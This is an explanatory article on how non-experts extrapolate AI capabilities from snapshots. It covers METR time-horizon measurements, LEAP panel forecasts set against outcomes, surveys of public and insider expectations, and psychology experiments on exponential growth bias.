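# How non-experts extrapolate future AI capabilities from snapshots of current systems

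## What does it mean to extrapolate AI capabilities from a snapshot?

Extrapolating means reasoning from observations to what lies outside their range, most often the future. Most people who have expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) are non-experts, people without professional knowledge of AI research. Non-experts include most legislators, officials, journalists and members of the public. They usually extrapolate from a snapshot, which is evidence of what AI can do at one moment, such as an afternoon with a chatbot, a company's demonstration or a headline about a test score.

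A snapshot of current AI systems doesn't show how fast their capabilities are changing. To turn it into a forecast, people have to add something else, perhaps an older impression, a chart, or a hunch about how technology usually develops. Psychologists have studied how people extrapolate mainly with savings, epidemics and sales figures, and much less with AI. Applying their findings to AI is therefore conjecture until someone tests them there.

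### Level, pace and date

A remark such as "AI will be able to do my job in ten years" contains three judgments: level (what AI can do now), pace (how fast that is changing) and date (when AI will reach a given level). People rarely state them separately, yet an error in any one spoils the forecast.

Simple arithmetic connects the three if growth is exponential, meaning that the quantity grows by a constant factor in each equal period of time. The doubling time is the time such a quantity takes to double, and then:

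waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left, which is four if the level has to rise from 1 to 16. Someone who puts the current level at half its true value will predict one doubling time too late, however distant the target. An error about the pace matters more because it scales the whole wait. Someone who thinks the doubling time is twice as long as it is will expect every future level to take twice as long to reach. People can also get the target wrong. Someone who treats a high exam score as proof that a system can do the job has set the target too low, and will expect the job to be automated too soon even if they have the level and pace right.

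### Why percentage scores mislead

Researchers track the level mostly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. The score is usually a percentage, and percentages make a poor ruler because they stop at 0 and 100. Statisticians often work with odds instead: the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, a score of 50% to odds of 1 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the log-odds, and it has no upper or lower limit. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The same step looks very different depending on where it starts:

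| Score before | Score after a step of 0.8 in log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 20% | 10 |
| 20% | about 36% | 16 |
| 50% | about 69% | 19 |
| 90% | about 95% | 5 |

Anyone following this system through headlines would see a modest gain, then a surge, then almost no progress, although the improvement is the same in every row. Near the top, it helps to count failures, because going from 90% to 95% halves them.

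Even people who follow the field closely get this wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gave two reasons why his earlier forecasts had been too slow. He had hedged between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as a rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. This is roughly true in log-odds, where the three rises are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Log-odds remove the distortion at the two ends of the percentage scale, though a year of research won't necessarily produce equal steps in log-odds either.

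The upper end matters most in practice because benchmarks saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer show progress. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. Another step of 0.8 would raise that score only to about 97%. The line on the chart therefore has to be nearly flat from here on, however much the systems improve at mathematics.

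That flattening is an example of an S-curve, growth that first looks exponential, then slows and levels off. A system whose log-odds rise steadily will trace an S-curve on any percentage benchmark because scores cannot exceed 100%. An S-curve in the ability itself would mean that AI progress was really slowing. Non-experts who see a flat line can easily confuse the two.

### Time horizon

In March 2025, METR, a research non-profit, introduced the time horizon, a measure whose scale has no such ceiling. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, a 2023 model with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, which succeeds about half the time on a software task that takes a person 4 minutes. The time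 horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

To obtain the number, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve. In the formula that Nguyen and Fithian set out, with t for the human time:

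log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α is the system's ability and β is the amount by which its log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The chance of success is 50% when the log-odds are zero, and solving for t gives a 50% time horizon of 2^(α/β). If β is the same for all systems, the time horizon doubles each time α rises by β. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.8. Then each row of the table above corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, even the last, where the score rose by only 5 points.

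The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. When Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend. The method does not assume that trend, because it does not use release dates in the fitting.

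### One hour, doubling every six months

Two people can agree that an AI system has a time horizon of 1 hour, up from 30 minutes six months earlier, and still extrapolate differently. One assumes that every six months the time horizon will keep doubling, while the other assumes that it will keep gaining 30 minutes.

| Time from now | Doubling every six months | Adding 30 minutes every six months |
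|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 months | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 12 months | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 18 months | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 16 hours | 3 hours |

After six months the two forecasts are only half an hour apart, but after two years the compound forecast is more than five times the additive one. The error in dates is even larger. Someone who adds expects a time horizon of 16 hours in fifteen years instead of two years. Psychologists use the term exponential growth bias for the tendency to underestimate compound growth. Two related tendencies are trend damping, which is forecasting a flatter continuation than the trend in the data implies, and anchoring, which is starting from a salient value, such as the latest observation, and adjusting too little from it.

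Two observations cannot settle which of the two people is right, since going from 30 minutes to 1 hour could mean adding a fixed amount or multiplying by a fixed factor. A longer record can settle it. METR compared several curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the eventual ceiling. Growth may still level off some day, but nobody can tell from the chart in advance where the ceiling would be.

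Charts of the time horizon often use a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1 to 2 hours is then as tall as the step from 8 to 16 hours, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. The forecast that adds 30 minutes each time is a straight line on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one it gradually flattens.

### The measured pace

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The result depends heavily on the starting point. The last two columns below are calculated from the doubling times.

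| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time from 1 hour to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 26 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 17 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 12 months |

The six-month doubling time in the worked example is thus close to the long-run pace and slower than the recent one. For the period since 2023, METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the previous set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period.

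If the post-2023 doubling time holds, a person whose impression of AI is a year old underestimates the length of software tasks it can now complete by a factor of about seven, even before making any mistake about the future. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields of work, but from very different starting levels, so the factor of seven may apply to those fields better than the task lengths do.

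Researchers can estimate the growth rate of AI time horizons more reliably than the horizons themselves. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, with a range from 170 to 729. The estimates are uncertain partly because long tasks are expensive to time. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every value by the same factor moves the trend line up or down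 without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, an expert who works at METR, illustrates the three judgments. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the central guess to 24 because the recent pace might be faster. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative. The main error was in the judgment of pace, but it would be rash to correct it by drawing a line through the last two points. Growth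 from 5 to 12 hours in two and a half months would mean a doubling time of about two months, but the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is barely above the level from which the forecast began. Cotra's reassessment relied partly on other evidence, such as long programming projects that AI agents had completed.

An interval that wide is a symptom of saturation, which also affects the time horizon. The scale has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

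### Bias and calibration

Along with a central guess, Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Forecasts like this can be biased, meaning that the point forecasts are too low or too high on average, or poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the forecast events happen. Cotra's probabilities imply 60% confidence in the range from 15 to 40 hours. One miss would be only weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% ranges should miss about four times in ten over many forecasts.

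Bias and overconfidence can occur separately. A forecaster whose errors fall evenly on both sides has no bias, but is badly overconfident if only three in ten of their 60% ranges contain the outcome. Another may guess too low nearly every time and still give ranges wide enough to contain six outcomes in ten, with almost all the other outcomes falling above the ranges.

Most experiments on extrapolation measure only bias. Researchers show participants a series or a growth rate, ask for a single number and compare it with the correct one. In the worked example, a legislator might expect 3 hours in two years but give 16 hours a one-in-five chance, while a colleague also expects 3 hours but considers 16 impossible. Researchers who asked only for the number would record the same error for both, although only the first legislator sees a reason to prepare for 16 hours.

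## Have lay forecasts of AI been too slow?

Most non-expert forecasts of AI capabilities that can be checked so far have been too low, some by a wide margin. But the record is short and comes mainly from one research project and a few benchmarks. The experts in that project usually forecast too low as well. People who expected AI to have little effect on growth and jobs by now have been right.

A 2017 survey asked lay people about AI milestones, but much of the polling since then has asked for opinions that can't be scored. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and found that the public and AI experts made very different predictions. However, it asked for views on AI's impact over the next twenty years, not for predictions of anything that could later be measured.

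### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of measurable forecasts, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its three groups. The first is 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The second is 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on world events. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They qualify by accuracy, not knowledge of AI, so many are probably non-experts.

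The third group is 1,400 members of the US public. The institute recruited mainly people who had taken part actively in its earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. It weighted the answers to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party, but this can't correct for other ways in which keen survey participants think differently from people who would never join such a panel.

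LEAP's public participants also get more information than a snapshot. Each question comes with background and, where possible, a historical baseline, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on a survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. So LEAP measures how well attentive non-experts forecast when given a recent figure, and people who have only tried a chatbot may guess quite differently.

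Careless answers don't seem to explain the public's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared participants who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares LEAP's median forecasts with what happened. The institute collected the FrontierMath forecasts in the summer of 2025, the forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming benchmark) in November and December 2025, and the time horizon forecasts in April and May 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, only the experts' median is exact. The other two entries are based on Todd's statement that his own forecast of 23% was well above the average of every group.

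| Measure and target date | Public | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 27% | 31% | close to experts | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 38% | 55% | close to experts | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 50% | 75% | close to experts | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | below 23% | 14% | below 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
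| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Before forecasting FrontierMath, participants read that the best AI system had solved 19% of the problems in April 2025. In August, soon after they had answered, another model scored 29%, more than the public expected by the end of the year. Measured in log-odds, the public's median forecast for the end of 2025 implied 44% of the rise that occurred, and the experts' median implied 62%. The longer forecasts were worse, with the public expecting a rise in log-odds by the end of 2030 about a third as large as the one AI had achieved by September 2026.

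Participants also gave a 25th and a 75th percentile, the values they thought the outcome had a 25% and a 75% chance of staying below. For the end of 2025, the median 75th percentile was 35% among the public and 41% among experts, so a score of 40% was above the public's typical range and just inside the experts'. For the end of 2030, the figures were 65% for the public and 93% for experts, and AI passed both more than four years early. The public's two misses on the same benchmark are only weak evidence of poor calibration, but they show that the results exceeded the public's ranges as well as its central guesses.

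The gap looks even larger on LiveCodeBench Pro, but the scale is coarse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years ahead of the second forecast. A comment below those results points out that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved problems and 14% means about two. As a measure of ability, a single score on that subset has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Todd's figure of 53% would be eight problems out of 15. The forecasts were clearly too low, but the percentages make the error seem more precise than it is.

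LEAP defined the time horizon as the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, which is shorter than the 50% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives it as 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The public's median forecast was 3 hours by the end of the year, or one doubling in eight months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts for the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

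All three medians were far below the trend. At METR's estimated post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, the 80% time horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours and reported in October that this seemed on track. Trend damping would produce forecasts as low as the medians, but we can't tell from medians alone how people arrived at their forecasts.

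A low forecast can also come from a wrong starting point. In another LEAP question, participants forecast the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. Most expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But the survey form had shown a 2024 baseline of 2%, from an early version of a study whose estimate was later revised to about 4.1%. Relative to the baseline they saw, participants had predicted a doubling. If the later figures are comparable, the share actually grew by only about 40%, so participants underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated how fast it was growing.

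Over the following months, the public's average forecast of AI's impact rose less than those of experts and superforecasters. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, participants rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 meant a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 meant a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 (from 7.18 to 7.25) for the public.

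### Experts and superforecasters

Skilled forecasters have also been too slow. Todd, a LEAP panellist since August 2025, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while experts had done somewhat better. He notes, for example, that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but their combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July.

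LEAP's published medians only partly support this ranking. The superforecasters' median on FrontierMath was close to the experts' and well above the public's, and their median on the time horizon was the highest of the three groups. But they were the most cautious about driverless taxis. Autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and the median forecasts for the end of 2030 were 8% from superforecasters, 12% from the public and 20% from experts. The outcome is not yet known. People with strong records of forecasting world events have still sometimes underestimated AI, and on some questions superforecasters have done as badly as the public or worse.

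An earlier tournament gave a similar result. Its participants made their forecasts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Educated members of the public were substantially less accurate than either group, but that comparison covers all the topics in the tournament, including nuclear war and pandemics, so it doesn't show how far the public lagged on AI.

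Some forecasts by AI researchers have been decades too slow. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. In his assessment, the leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly so.

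Professional background made little difference to forecasts within LEAP's expert group. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of them, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Overall, the public expected modestly slower progress than the experts. Where the two groups differed significantly, the public predicted slower progress more than three times as often as faster progress. But in random pairs of one expert and one member of the public, the expert expected faster progress only about 58% of the time, excluding ties. On one question, though, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of new drug sales in 2027 than the experts did (2.5% versus 1.6%).

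Not every set of forecasts has been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a different survey with the 2025 results. Those medians were about right on FrontierMath, where LEAP's panel was 9 to 13 points too low for the same date, and on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. They were fairly close on two other benchmarks but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

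### Growth and jobs

Forecasts about the economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now, and in October 2026 he judged that there had been none. This doesn't show that low forecasts of capability were right, because slow adoption by companies can keep the economic effects small even when AI improves quickly. Todd expected that combination, but someone who wrongly expected AI to improve slowly could have made the same economic forecast.

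In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate expectations about AI capabilities from expectations about their economic effects. They compared forecasts by academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Participants first forecast how the economy would turn out. They then assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030 and repeated their economic forecasts assuming each scenario had come true.

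In the slow scenario, for example, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one it can do almost all five-day jobs, and in the rapid one it surpasses all freelance software engineers. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human, and the scenarios don't specify how widely people use it.

The median respondent in all five groups, including the public, expected substantial advances by 2030. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4% on average. Yet the median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5% in every group, slightly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium term. Even in the rapid scenario, the experts expected growth of only around 4%. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to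 fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

Forecasts differed much more within each group than between groups. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of the public, a low forecast of AI's economic impact is weak evidence of what someone expects of the technology itself. None of these economic forecasts has reached its target date.

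### The AI expectations gap

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found a much larger gap between insiders and outsiders. In August 2026, 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly the same questions. Of the US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the employees. More than half of the employees, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

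The researchers presented eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to Nobel-level science, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the two groups judged AI's present abilities similarly. Since they expect very different abilities four years later, they must disagree about the pace of progress, which makes the survey unusually relevant to extrapolation.

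The two groups don't fully agree about the present, though. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. The two groups may agree on what AI can do and still have seen very different amounts of it in their own work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. From this the researchers infer that the public and the staff differ in their experiences of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market.

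This can be true even though Karger and colleagues traced disagreement mainly to the economic effects of AI. They explained differences among experts about long-run growth and employment, while the Anthropic study compares the public with the staff of a single company. The results do differ on how much growth the public expects. Sacher and colleagues used Anthropic's economic model to calculate annual growth in 2030 from each person's answers about capabilities, adoption and time savings. The result was 5.4% for the median US adult and 17.1% for the median employee. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median forecast was 2.5%. The 5.4% figure is calculated from people's other beliefs, and few members of the public may expect that much growth themselves.

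Anthropic sells AI systems and benefits when customers, investors and governments expect those systems to become powerful. Its employees depend on the same expectations, and the researchers did not weight the results of the internal poll of employees. Sacher and colleagues chose the employees because they build and use frontier AI every day. That is a good reason to ask for their forecasts, but it does not mean the public's forecasts should be judged against them. The gap between 39% and 91% would measure the public's error only if the employees turned out to be right.

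The public sample has weaknesses as well. Morning Consult, a polling company, drew it from an online panel that people join by choice, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet. The figure of 39% comes from only half of the participants, who answered about 2030, while the other half answered about 2027. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left these answers out of the percentages. Including them would lower the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff could skip questions but could not choose "don't know". When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the 39% figure had risen to 44%, the largest change on any item.

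"Nobel-level discovery" is also open to interpretation, so the two groups' answers could differ partly because they have different events in mind. Some people may imagine an AI system that chooses a problem and solves it alone, while others imagine one that helps a team of scientists. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and someone who counts that as AI's discovery could say that AI has already reached the milestone. The Nobel committees often wait many years before honouring a discovery, so the question may still be in dispute in 2030 unless people agree on another judge beforehand.

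### How wording changes the answers

Researchers can use two forms of question to ask when a technology will arrive. In the fixed-year form, they name a year and ask how likely the technology is to arrive by then. In the fixed-probability form, they name a probability, often 50%, and ask for the year by which arrival becomes that likely. A consistent forecaster would express the same beliefs either way, but in large surveys led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave later forecasts under the fixed-year form. Whether a group seems to expect fast or slow progress can therefore depend on which form a survey uses.

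The choice of event to forecast matters at least as much. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. Yet in their 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. If wording can shift specialists' median forecast by 69 years, two polls of the public could differ by a decade even when respondents hold the same beliefs.

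LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 shows a related contrast between two ways of forecasting the 80% time horizon. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, but its median date for reaching 8 hours was 2037. Together, these answers imply that the time horizon would take eight months to double from 1.5 to 3 hours and more than seven years for each doubling after that. The median date for 8 hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. At the doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would reach 8 hours by March 2027.

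The public may really expect progress to almost stop after 2026. People may also stay near the current value when asked for a length, but choose a comfortably distant year when asked for a date. The two medians may also come from different people. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign respondents to the two question forms and compare the implied pace.

One LEAP question led to a public dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked participants to predict which scenario LEAP panellists would choose in 2030 as the best description of the world. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answers as the chance of each scenario coming true, with 23% for rapid progress among experts and 26% among the public. But the answers also depended on beliefs about the panel, since a person certain of rapid progress might still expect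 many panellists to deny it. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics raised the problem, the pseudonymous writer titotal published a full analysis of the error, and the institute revised both its report and the announcement. The dispute makes it hard to interpret one of the few questions on which the public seemed to expect faster progress than experts did.

The answer options in a survey also affect its results, as polls of attitudes to AI show. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In one of them, by Pew, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Roser notes that fewer people report a positive view when a survey offers a middle answer. These polls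 measure attitudes and not forecasts, but they suggest that the size of any particular gap between public and expert forecasts is less certain than the finding that the public expects slower progress, which recurs under many wordings.

### Which forecasts anyone can check

Few LEAP questions have resolved. The institute asks five or six a month, many about 2030 or 2040, and Todd's comparison uses only a handful. He tallied only five of his own forecasts. Three outcomes fell inside his intervals, and the other two were far above them.

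Early results also make forecasts look too low because of how these questions resolve. Many of them ask for the highest score or the longest time horizon that AI will have reached by a certain date, and a record can only rise. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Anyone who counts errors before then will find the low ones first, even if high ones are equally common. For example, Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He thinks it may prove too optimistic, but in October it was too early to count it as a miss. The FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem because their deadline has passed, and they were too low in all three groups.

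The results are also not independent. The same few AI models raised the scores in mathematics and programming and lengthened the time horizon, so one unexpectedly fast period could make forecasters wrong on all three measures. The institute takes its questions from research papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the writings of AI leaders, its advisers and the participants themselves. People who propose questions probably favour benchmarks that are in the news and on which AI still has room to improve. Tasks on which AI has made little progress for years attract less interest, and a forecast of little change might be accurate for them. LEAP's questions on driverless taxis and AI-discovered drugs, which depend on regulators and customers as well as the technology, cannot be scored until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

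## Why do people underestimate exponential growth?

Two mistakes lead people to underestimate exponential growth. Some people infer too small a growth factor from the figures they see, while others know the factor but fail to compound it. Psychologists and economists have documented both mistakes since the 1970s, mostly using imaginary pollution figures and questions about savings. None of the experiments in this section involved AI, so we can only conjecture that the same mistakes caused the LEAP panel's low forecasts.

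### A pollution index and a pond

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published what Levy and Tasoff believe was the first experiment on the subject (*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, 2012). Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years, in tables and in graphs, and asked them to extrapolate it by intuition. A series of this kind runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 five years after the last figure.

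They described the answers with a simple model. If the true yearly growth factor is g, people multiply by a smaller factor:

perceived factor = w × g^s

A person's forecast of exponential growth can be described by s, the share of the exponent they take into account, and w, their general willingness to give large numbers. Both would be 1 for an accurate forecaster. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), s was about 0.20 with tables and 0.04 with graphs for most participants, while w was usually 1 or slightly more.

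For the series above, someone with w = 1 and s = 0.20 multiplies the index by 1.22 each year and expects it to reach about 400 after five years, less than 2% of the actual value. With s = 0.04, the forecast is about 180. An s of 0.20 also makes the doubling time seem five times as long as it is.

Wagenaar and Han Timmers later replaced the numbers with pictures. *Thinking about doing* (Zhang, McDougle and Leonard, 2022) briefly describes their experiment, in which participants watched duckweed spread over a pond and predicted how long it would take to cover the whole surface. If the weed doubles its area every day, it covers only one-sixteenth of the pond four days before filling it, and nothing in the picture suggests that the pond will soon be covered.

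People forecast exponential growth less accurately when they observe it more often. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 psychology students the same growth as a series of three, five or seven numbers and gave them 20 seconds to extrapolate each series. The second column below is calculated from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers for the slowest of the four growth rates. The correct answer in every row is about 8,100.

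| Figures shown | Students' answers | Repeating the last gain | Simplest polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 20, 148 | about 780 | 404 | 737 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | about 440 | 520 | 2,625 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | about 320 | 580 | 4,035 |

The students did worse when they saw more figures. If they had been repeating the last gain, they would have done slightly better, because closely spaced figures show the latest pace more accurately. Their answers also contradict the psychologist G. V. Jones's theory that people fit the simplest polynomial (a curve built from powers of time, such as t² and t³) that passes through all the points. His theory fits the answers students gave after seeing three figures, but it predicts far higher answers than they gave after seeing five or seven.

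Wagenaar and Timmers thought that people estimate the pace of growth from a few early differences between figures. In the series of seven figures, the first two differences are only 2 and 5, whereas the series of three begins with a jump of 17. The fitted values of s, which measures how strongly the students responded to the growth rate, were close to zero in all three groups. Those who saw three figures just had a stronger feeling that the answer would be large. If this carries over to AI, people who notice every minor release may expect slower progress than people who look once a year.

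Researchers have not settled which mental process causes the underestimation. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, considered the underestimation well documented but the process behind it unclear. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extrapolate scatterplots. The participants extended straight trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. The researchers could explain this if people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which also bends upwards but falls further and further behind. A version of the polynomial theory may therefore hold for noisy graphs, even though it fails for short tables of numbers.

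### Falling series

Timmers and Wagenaar tried to make exponential growth understandable to ordinary citizens by presenting the inverse of the growing quantity. As a population grows, for example, the land available per person shrinks, and as prices rise, a dollar buys less petrol. They showed falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, who had 30 seconds for each. Among the students who predicted a later value, the best quarter gave nearly correct answers.

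The others still made errors, but much smaller ones than with rising series. For series that started near 1,000, the median student's fitted values were w = 0.92 and s = 0.54. If the true fall is about 10% a year, such a student expects 50% of the last value to remain after five years, instead of the correct 61%. If it is about 50% a year, the student expects 10% to remain instead of 3%. This second estimate is wrong by a factor of about three, compared with 55 in the pollution example.

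If people subtracted the same amount every year, that would explain the 50% but not the 10%, because a value that loses half of its starting size every year reaches zero after two years. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that people do not simply extrapolate in a straight line. They thought falling series were easier because the first numbers are already large and the answer must lie between the last number and zero, a much narrower range than for a rising series.

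Other students named the year in which a falling series would reach a given level. The correct year was always 1980, and three-quarters of the answers were no later than 1980 or 1982, depending on the size of the starting numbers. So asking for a date doesn't always produce the late answers that LEAP's public gave for a time horizon of 8 hours. But the time horizon is rising, and Timmers and Wagenaar did not ask for dates with rising series in this experiment.

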